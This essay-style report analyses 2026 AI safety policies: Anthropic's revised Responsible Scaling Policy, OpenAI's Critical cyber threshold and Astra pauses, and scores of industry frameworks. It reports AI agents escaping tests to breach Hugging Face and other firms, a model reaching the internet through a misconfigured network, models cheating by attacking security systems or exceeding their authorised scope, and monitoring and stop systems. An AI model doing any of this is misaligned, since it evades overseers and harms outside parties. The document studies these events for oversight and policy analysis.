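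Karnofsky concludes that a target motivates the most work when it is ambitious but achievable. He says he would run a five-kilometre race faster if he were trying to beat his personal record than if he were trying to beat the world record. Anthropic had based its old targets on what would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could meet them.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky objects to having a company promise to stop when it reaches a requirement it cannot meet, mainly because he thinks the promise would take effect at the wrong time. He attributes this to a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous.

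Anthropic's original plan assumed that a model would cross a recognisable threshold and that the company would then use its test results to persuade governments and rivals to act. In biology, however, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. Those results were also ambiguous, and developers release stronger models before such trials finish.

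Under the old rule, Anthropic would have had to stop at the beginning of the grey zone, when it could no longer show that the risk was low. Karnofsky expects that it could persuade others of the danger only at the end, perhaps much later. If it paused in between, he thinks most people would consider it alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also argues that a proposal to stop competing is most credible when it comes from the leader, so a company that had already fallen behind would have less influence over regulation. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but doubts anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

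This argument is stronger against a rule that automatically requires stopping under uncertainty than against promises to stop in general. For example, Anthropic could have promised to pause once it had strong evidence of danger, and kept the weaker duty to strengthen its safeguards while the evidence was unclear. Karnofsky's worry about defining the right circumstances also applies to that promise, but less so, because he says strong evidence would be needed to persuade other people.

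Karnofsky also considered leaving the old text in place until Anthropic had to use its exception. He rejected this partly because employees would have been working from two incompatible plans. He also thought a last-minute retreat would teach rivals that they could scrap their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. He expected nobody to respond if Anthropic used the exception, though he said many people imagined it would usefully alarm the public.

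### What replaced the duty to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps a list of dangerous capabilities but gives two responses to each, one that Anthropic plans to carry out whatever its rivals do and one that it thinks the whole industry should adopt to keep the risk low. The table summarises both as they stand in version 3.4.

| If AI systems can... | Anthropic plans to... | The industry should show that... |
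|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | Individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Even well-funded groups will not become much more likely to cause one |
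| Sabotage work in places that depend heavily on them, such as AI companies | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | The systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Greatly accelerate research, especially on AI itself | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish the results | Neither states nor the company's own insiders, including its chief executive, can use the systems to cause a catastrophe, and the systems will not cause one themselves |

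In the last row, Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced", but it recommends security roughly at RAND's fourth level. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic illustrated the difficulty of the old requirements by citing RAND's view that the fifth level was not yet possible. The security it now recommends is one level lower, and Nevo thought a few developers might already have begun work on it. RAND's view of the fifth level is therefore weaker evidence of that difficulty than it seemed. Anthropic may still have been unable to reach the fourth level in time, and Karnofsky thought it could not without slowing down.

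Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it can stop waiting if it loses its lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if several companies are level and one is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for dropping the old duty.

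The company must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some it uses only internally. If it thinks the industry's total risk is high, but justifies continuing partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it must compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. These requirements preserve part of METR's original exception, which also required a company to admit the danger openly.

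Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how such an assessment works. It defends eight claims about the danger that a model secretly works against its developers, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It separately lists limitations, including that those abilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. Readers can challenge each claim, which was harder when a company only announced that a model fell below a threshold. Anthropic still chooses the claims and decides what to redact. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information important for judging the risk, although the trust can request one at any time.

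The third new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, contains the ambitious but achievable targets that Karnofsky wanted. Anthropic may change these public goals, though it says it will try not to weaken one just because it has failed to reach it. By April 2026 it had met two of them by launching its ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met a harder goal on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an internal system that found jailbreaks of its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of meeting this goal.

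These results modestly support Karnofsky. Launching projects and writing a report are easy goals, but the jailbreak system was a real research problem with a clear comparison to beat. However, Anthropic made the comparison itself, and a company that chooses its own goals can choose ones it expects to reach. A harder test is whether it adds goals that would slow it down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development in its October roadmap. This comes closer to such a goal, but it is still only a policy proposal.

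### The case that Anthropic broke its word

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, published a long criticism, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in April 2026. He credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he thinks that the promises were real, that people relied on them, and that breaking them has made it harder for companies and governments to trust and coordinate with Anthropic, or with one another. He argues that withdrawing a promise has bad consequences for whoever made it, even if the promise was a mistake.

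Someone who joined Anthropic or publicly defended it because it had promised to stop cannot undo those decisions. Karnofsky answers that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, and asks readers to judge each revision on its merits. That is a fair way to decide whether the new policy is better, but it does not settle whether Anthropic owed something to people who had acted on the old one, especially when the policy's first sentence called it a public commitment.

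In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz described the new text as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can judge for itself whether an argument is strong enough and can rewrite the policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. He also noted that Anthropic describes its industry recommendations as what it would take to keep the risk low, so by its own account doing less is not enough. He cites the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who said that if Anthropic fell short of those recommendations, its experiment in governing itself would have failed.

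A limit does little to constrain a company that can revise it whenever it starts to bind. The old policy had the same weakness. Since at least 2024, the board, after consulting the trust, has been able to approve changes proposed by the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy. Karnofsky replies that revision is much harder than this sounds, since he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year. Yet Anthropic then issued four more versions in under five months, as many revisions as it had made in the previous two and a half years. Most of the later changes were small, and version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight. But three of the four versions changed the definition of a capability threshold, so whatever slowed the 2026 rewrite does not seem to have protected the thresholds from revision.

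GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, criticises the revision more mildly in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It values the Risk Reports and the Roadmap but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow.

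That preference depends on whether Anthropic would have broken the old promise, which nobody can now test. Karnofsky thinks no frontier company would pause for long because of such a policy. If he is right, version 3.0 gave up little protection and corrected a false impression. The promise may still have had some effect before it applied, because a company that faces even a moderate chance of having to stop has a reason to prepare early, as Kleit's model showed. According to Karnofsky, this didn't happen with ASL-4, because the requirement seemed too far out of reach to be worth preparing for.

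Anthropic's supporters can also point to what the company has done without a binding promise. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of complaints about the company, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with his own list, which included the company's strict biology filters, its support for California's safety law and its delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz agreed that these were large sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had forced the company to act in several cases. Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety, but it doesn't let outsiders predict when they will do so again, as a commitment is meant to.

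If no company can keep the risk low alone, more depends on governments. Karnofsky hopes regulators will read the revision as an admission that they cannot leave safety to companies, but he concedes they may dismiss the recommendations as empty talk. One reader accused him of avoiding responsibility for the lack of regulation. Amodei has since proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

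### Whether strict targets distorted Anthropic's judgement

Karnofsky's claim about ASL-3 has good support. Anthropic's official account matches his, and the company's published research on classifiers shows that the work produced results. His claim that the higher requirements put pressure on risk assessments rests mainly on his own testimony, and he is defending a change he led. He began arguing for the rewrite about three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so his original reason cannot have been only that the third level worked and the fourth did not.

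Some evidence fits his account. The admission that staff at a safety-focused company felt pressure to find their models harmless was embarrassing, which makes it more credible. EPA officials facing a similar pressure had put off listing pollutants under section 112. And two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, its newest model, had crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, and that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". Pressure can sway a subjective judgement more easily. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which counts against the idea that it was hiding the danger.

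Karnofsky also predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once an unwelcome finding had less serious consequences. The company soon provided a partial test of this prediction. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, quotes the documents Anthropic filed with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. On 10 November 2026 the company told investors that it had met its AI research threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The article quotes the definition from version 3.4, which appears to have still been in force.

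That definition requires AI progress to be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as it has ever been for an extended period without such help. Anthropic had changed the wording in July to exclude a case in which AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress level. Its August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted text, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97 and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

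The November announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction but is weak evidence for it, because AI capabilities had advanced since August and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose bad news early. The August figures suggest that close judgements about a threshold can still go in the company's favour even when crossing it no longer means stopping. The new policy did at least give METR enough access to report this publicly.

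The announcement gives more support to the critics' complaint about limits. Less than nine months after Anthropic dropped its implied duty to pause unilaterally, it declared that it had met a threshold of the kind that would have triggered that duty. The old and new thresholds are defined differently, so the old one might not have applied. But Karnofsky had expected models to reach such thresholds soon, and wanted to change the policy before they did. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to respond with security projects, monitoring and reports, much of which it had already begun.

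Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can still choose to stop. On 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

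## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied duty to pause, but OpenAI still had a written one. If a model reached the top level in OpenAI's framework, the company had to halt development until it had specified strong enough safeguards. In August, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level. It stopped some work on Astra, continued the rest and released the model within a month.

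Karnofsky had predicted in February that no company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down several times later in the year, but these pauses are an imperfect early test of his prediction, because several followed security incidents and outsiders could confirm very little about them.

### What High and Critical required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It deals only with "severe harm", by which OpenAI means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

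A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

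| Level | During development | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| High | Meet OpenAI's High security standard; for cyber models, also guard against harmful actions by the model itself before large-scale internal use | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Critical | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, then sufficiently minimise the risk throughout development | The same test, applied to a more dangerous model |

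OpenAI gave several pages of examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. It wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Anthropic had left its own upper levels largely undefined for the same reason, but OpenAI explicitly required a halt if a model reached Critical before the safeguards were defined.

OpenAI's leaders decide when the halt begins and ends, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the leaders appoint its members and can act without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

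The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it publicly. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to back this up.

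OpenAI therefore cannot use the clause just because it fears what a rival might do. Once a rival has acted, though, OpenAI can measure the added risk against a world that the rival has already made more dangerous, which could lead to the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum described. OpenAI can also lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer with such a model. It did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

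### From suspicion to release

OpenAI reached its preliminary conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August and published it the next day. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, stronger protection for the model's weights and monitoring of all of Astra's actions as an agent. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

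This was still a suspicion, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. That affected how much work had to stop, because the framework requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but requires a halt only once a model reaches the threshold. While testing continued, OpenAI could keep working on anything that met the new controls. On 18 August a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold, and the company was moving safety research to the secured systems first.

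OpenAI made the formal designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws had been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In other trials led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

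In the same announcement, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. The designation therefore did not cause a halt, because by OpenAI's account the company had already met the conditions for ending one. Any slowdown the threshold caused came mostly in the 25 days between the suspicion and the designation.

OpenAI made its suspicion public within a day and used the time to build protections, so it does not seem to have been evading its own rule. But a developer that can keep working under conditions while a finding is pending has some control over whether it ever has to halt fully. A less candid company could leave a model under assessment for as long as it liked, much as the EPA left pollutants under study for years.

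OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with limits on what most users could do. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing sample attacks to demonstrate a flaw. At first, only a group of testers could use the model for such work, and more defenders were to get access later. OpenAI also warned that its checks might block legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

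On 5 November OpenAI released a second model with a Critical rating, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. OpenAI announced no new halt for this model. Such a threshold may slow a company mainly the first time one of its models reaches it, while the company builds protections that later models can reuse.

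### Whether the safeguards matched the framework

Because OpenAI had never listed the safeguards for a Critical model, readers can compare what it did only with the framework's general demands.

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI had done by Astra's release |
|---|---|
| A specified Critical standard | Set two broad goals: prevent attackers from using Astra for serious cyberattacks, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself |
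| An updated framework, which OpenAI expected to publish before any model reached Critical | Announced that it would revise the framework |
| Protection against misuse | Trained Astra to refuse more requests, added classifiers and restricted access to advanced cyber work |
| Protection against the model's own actions, including during development | Isolated its research systems, monitored Astra's tool use and tested the model's alignment before internal use |
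| A judgement that the remaining risk was low enough | Made that judgement itself, after internal and external testing |

On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this improvement, refusals alone could not meet a Critical standard, because attackers can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. Real attempts are not independent, and an answer would also have to get past the classifiers.

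OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave unprompted. It gave each model very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where the model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests, and Astra's result means little without it. If Astra made no attempts in 50 tests, for example, its true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

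Monitoring is the weakest part of the comparison. The framework's examples of safeguards for High models included giving human reviewers a faithful and understandable account of the model's reasoning. Astra, a Critical model, was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor. OpenAI judged that better alignment and other protections made the safeguards sufficient overall.

OpenAI's protections were probably the strongest it had used. Nobody outside the company can tell whether they met a Critical standard, because its two broad goals do not specify how many attacks the safeguards must stop or how quickly.

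### Monitoring and its cost

OpenAI had not been monitoring every model that used tools in training. In July a group of its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model involved, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

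Under the new rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company must monitor all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) and all evaluations if the model uses tools and is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools.

The system first uses simple detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. It passes anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, the rules call for them to pause the work.

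OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the computing it monitors. The estimate covers only the computing that models use to produce output, so Constantin overstates it by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If output took up half the computing in a training run, monitoring would add about 10 per cent to the run. The overhead is still large compared with that of Anthropic's newest misuse filters, which add less than 1 per cent but look for a much narrower set of dangers.

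OpenAI later replayed the July incident through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This suggests that OpenAI could have prevented the breach with methods it could build within weeks. However, a replay is an easier test than a new incident, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong.

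In a new incident on 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But staff took two and a half hours to stop the task, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. If the alert was in the highest category, this was far slower than the August rules allowed.

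In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the model's software must check with Control Room before producing output, so researchers do not have to build a stop button into each experiment. The system shortens the time between a decision and its effect, but not the time people take to decide, which may have caused much of the delay in September.

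### The unpublished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, and has since published several accounts of its current practices. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, every research task in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety case before it could run.

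OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm.

None of these documents replaces the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten version by the start of December, three months after it designated its first Critical model. Its formal policy still called for a halt instead of setting a Critical standard, and its working rules were spread across announcements that it could change without revising any policy.

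The delay matters more because OpenAI now uses the framework for legal compliance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it complies with California's law and the European code of practice, and called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new practices may be stricter than the old text, but outsiders have no single set of rules to hold the company to.

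### What each company stopped, and why

| When | What stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| From July | OpenAI: output from frontier models in research tasks that could run code or reach the internet, until it had secured each task | The Hugging Face incident |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To secure training systems after the incident |
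| From 7 August | OpenAI: Astra work that fell short of the new security controls | Possible Critical cyber ability |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | To test safeguards and gather evidence of alignment |
| Several weeks in summer | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Alignment and security work |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet |
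| October | OpenAI: the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not met its safety standards |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | To improve weight security and alignment |

The restrictions on Astra from 7 August have the clearest link to a written threshold. The delay to the largest training run had a mixed cause. OpenAI attributed the new urgency to both the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary finding about Astra, which came so close together that nobody can say how long either alone would have delayed the run. OpenAI later linked the two-week pause to the incident.

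OpenAI halted the work for eleven days in September for reasons unrelated to reaching a new threshold. It found the cause and added two independent barriers to internet access. It also took its training systems offline, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes.

OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back for a different reason. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later said it was taking more time to meet its safety standards. Those standards may include the framework, but the company did not cite a newly crossed threshold.

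Anthropic reported its summer halts on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Earlier that month, Infosecurity Magazine had pointed readers to news that Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies, so incidents probably contributed to the halts.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November covered training as well as releases. The company delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News reports that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready in January. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It was also testing a rule against using a new top model in research on improving its successor for the first 14 days after training.

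Anthropic said that this decision was independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Anthropic's policy did not clearly require the delay either. The company had declared earlier that month that it had met its AI research threshold, but version 3.4 of the policy requires a delay in that case only in limited circumstances. The longest delay of known length in the table therefore seems to have come from the judgement of Anthropic's leaders.

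### How Karnofsky's prediction held up

Karnofsky's prediction holds if "significantly" means months. The written threshold delayed parts of Astra for a few weeks, and OpenAI released the model 27 days after first raising the alarm. OpenAI also paused training more broadly twice, for about 25 days in total, and attributed both pauses to incidents.

But the threshold did have an effect. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and some of those standards applied to Astra because it might be Critical. The July incident explains why the company tightened security in general, and it might have done so without the threshold. But the incident explains less well why Astra, which was not involved, faced stricter rules than other models.

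The events better fit another part of Karnofsky's argument, that targets work when they are ambitious but achievable. OpenAI got most of what it needed for Astra in weeks by isolating systems and extending monitoring that it already knew how to build. Nobody learned what OpenAI would have done if the Critical standard had required something it could not achieve, such as security against a leading state. OpenAI did not define the standard until the model arrived, which made it easier to choose one it could meet.

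He was also too pessimistic about slowing down in general, if Anthropic's account of its delay is accurate. In February he doubted that a company could define in advance when it should pause alone. Nine months later Anthropic, his employer, delayed its next model by at least six weeks without such a definition. The delay supports his case for leaving room for judgement, but outsiders have no way to predict the next pause. Amodei, who announced the delay, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

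Competition did not prevent any of these pauses, although OpenAI said that pausing hurt its competitive position. It complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, and argued for shared limits for that reason.

### Who could check

Outsiders could see when a company released a model, but not what work it had stopped internally. They could confirm that OpenAI had not released GPT-6.1 Astra, but not why. The public evidence for the August and September training pauses is almost entirely OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, published independent reports on the Hugging Face incident, but these did not audit the pause that followed.

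OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board committee could check the pauses, but the company has not published their findings. There is also some doubt about how much staff support they had. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

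ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI later agreed to give METR and three other groups "deep access" to its models and systems. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it may be able to check whether the new rules work in practice. The agreements came too late for these groups to observe the summer pauses as they happened.

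Anthropic's delay is also hard to verify because outsiders learned of its original plan, to begin pretraining in November, only when it announced the delay. The independent evaluators who now work inside the company have access similar to that of employees. If their remit covers training schedules, they could confirm what Anthropic had planned and whether it waits until January.

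## Compliance and enforcement across the industry

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to state when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". If safeguards could not keep a risk below that level, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's announcement. A signatory therefore could not use its inability to build a safeguard as an excuse for breaking the commitment.

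*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the text of the commitments, under which companies were also expected to explain how they chose their thresholds and to take advice from their home governments where appropriate. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies did not have to wait for the shared thresholds, so each set its own.

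Twelve companies had frameworks by the end of 2025. Ten were original signatories, and the other two, Magic and NVIDIA, signed later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China.

By METR's count, eight of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues scored how firm such promises were. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got the highest score, 50 per cent, and most of the others got 25 per cent or less. OpenAI promised to halt at its Critical threshold but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to pause training but was vaguer about released models. Meta would stop only if its model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophe,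 so it might not have to stop if a rival's model were equally dangerous. xAI said only that it "may" shut a system down.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. A framework scored 0 on a criterion it did not mention, 50 if it covered the criterion moderately but with important gaps, and 100 if its coverage was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers first scored the frameworks, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

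The team also calculated what an imaginary company would score if it copied the best provision on each criterion from its peers.

| Group of criteria | Median company | Best company | Combined best provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
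| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies have the least excuse. They could employ risk officers and internal auditors, as banks and airlines have long done, without any advance in safety research. Yet nine of the twelve scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and at least seven scored zero for internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is weak because companies have not adopted existing methods, whereas the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. They base the second point partly on the low combined score of 28 per cent for risk analysis, which is hard to reconcile with their own method. The combined score equals OpenAI's, although other companies beat OpenAI on several of the risk analysis criteria. For example, G42, an Emirati company, scored 90 per cent for describing the security its models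 would need, while OpenAI scored 10 per cent. Combining the best provisions should therefore give more than 28 per cent, so companies could probably improve their risk analysis too by copying one another.

Some gaps in this group reflect missing knowledge. No company stated what probability of severe harm it would accept, or set a measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent. No company described how it had decided what risk to accept either, though companies could have done so without knowing how to calculate the risk.

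Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without clear justification. In February 2025, xAI promised that outside testers would attack its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such testers fuller versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately, but now said only that it might. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its AI research threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. It also began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks when deciding whether to release a model. Stelling and colleagues accept that such changes may reflect learning, or affect only what a company says in public. But outsiders cannot tell without an explanation like the one Anthropic gave for its 2026 rewrite.

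### From documents to conduct

A company can behave better or worse than its framework suggests. xAI scored 75 per cent for its promises to tell the public about risks, yet it had released Grok 4 without the usual report on its testing. The scores measure whether a framework contains a provision, not whether the provision is good, so a company can score well with a clearly defined threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. Some scores are matters of judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall.

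For 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered the leaders. The leaders could learn from these companies. But some of these companies may have promised more because they are unlikely to build a dangerous model soon and don't expect to have to act on the promise.

The scoring also rewards firm promises whether or not the company can keep them, so a company that makes a promise it will not keep scores higher on the criterion for stopping than one that admits it will not stop. Anthropic received one of the four highest marks on that criterion partly because of a promise to pause that it later dropped.

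Even a clear numerical limit may not constrain a developer. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model a week later that had scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just under the limit. It may have been more honest, or xAI may have worked on it until it passed.

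Google's framework required new evaluations when an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects the update had been running on this model all along. Google may have done all the testing it promised, but users could not check this at the time.

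### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

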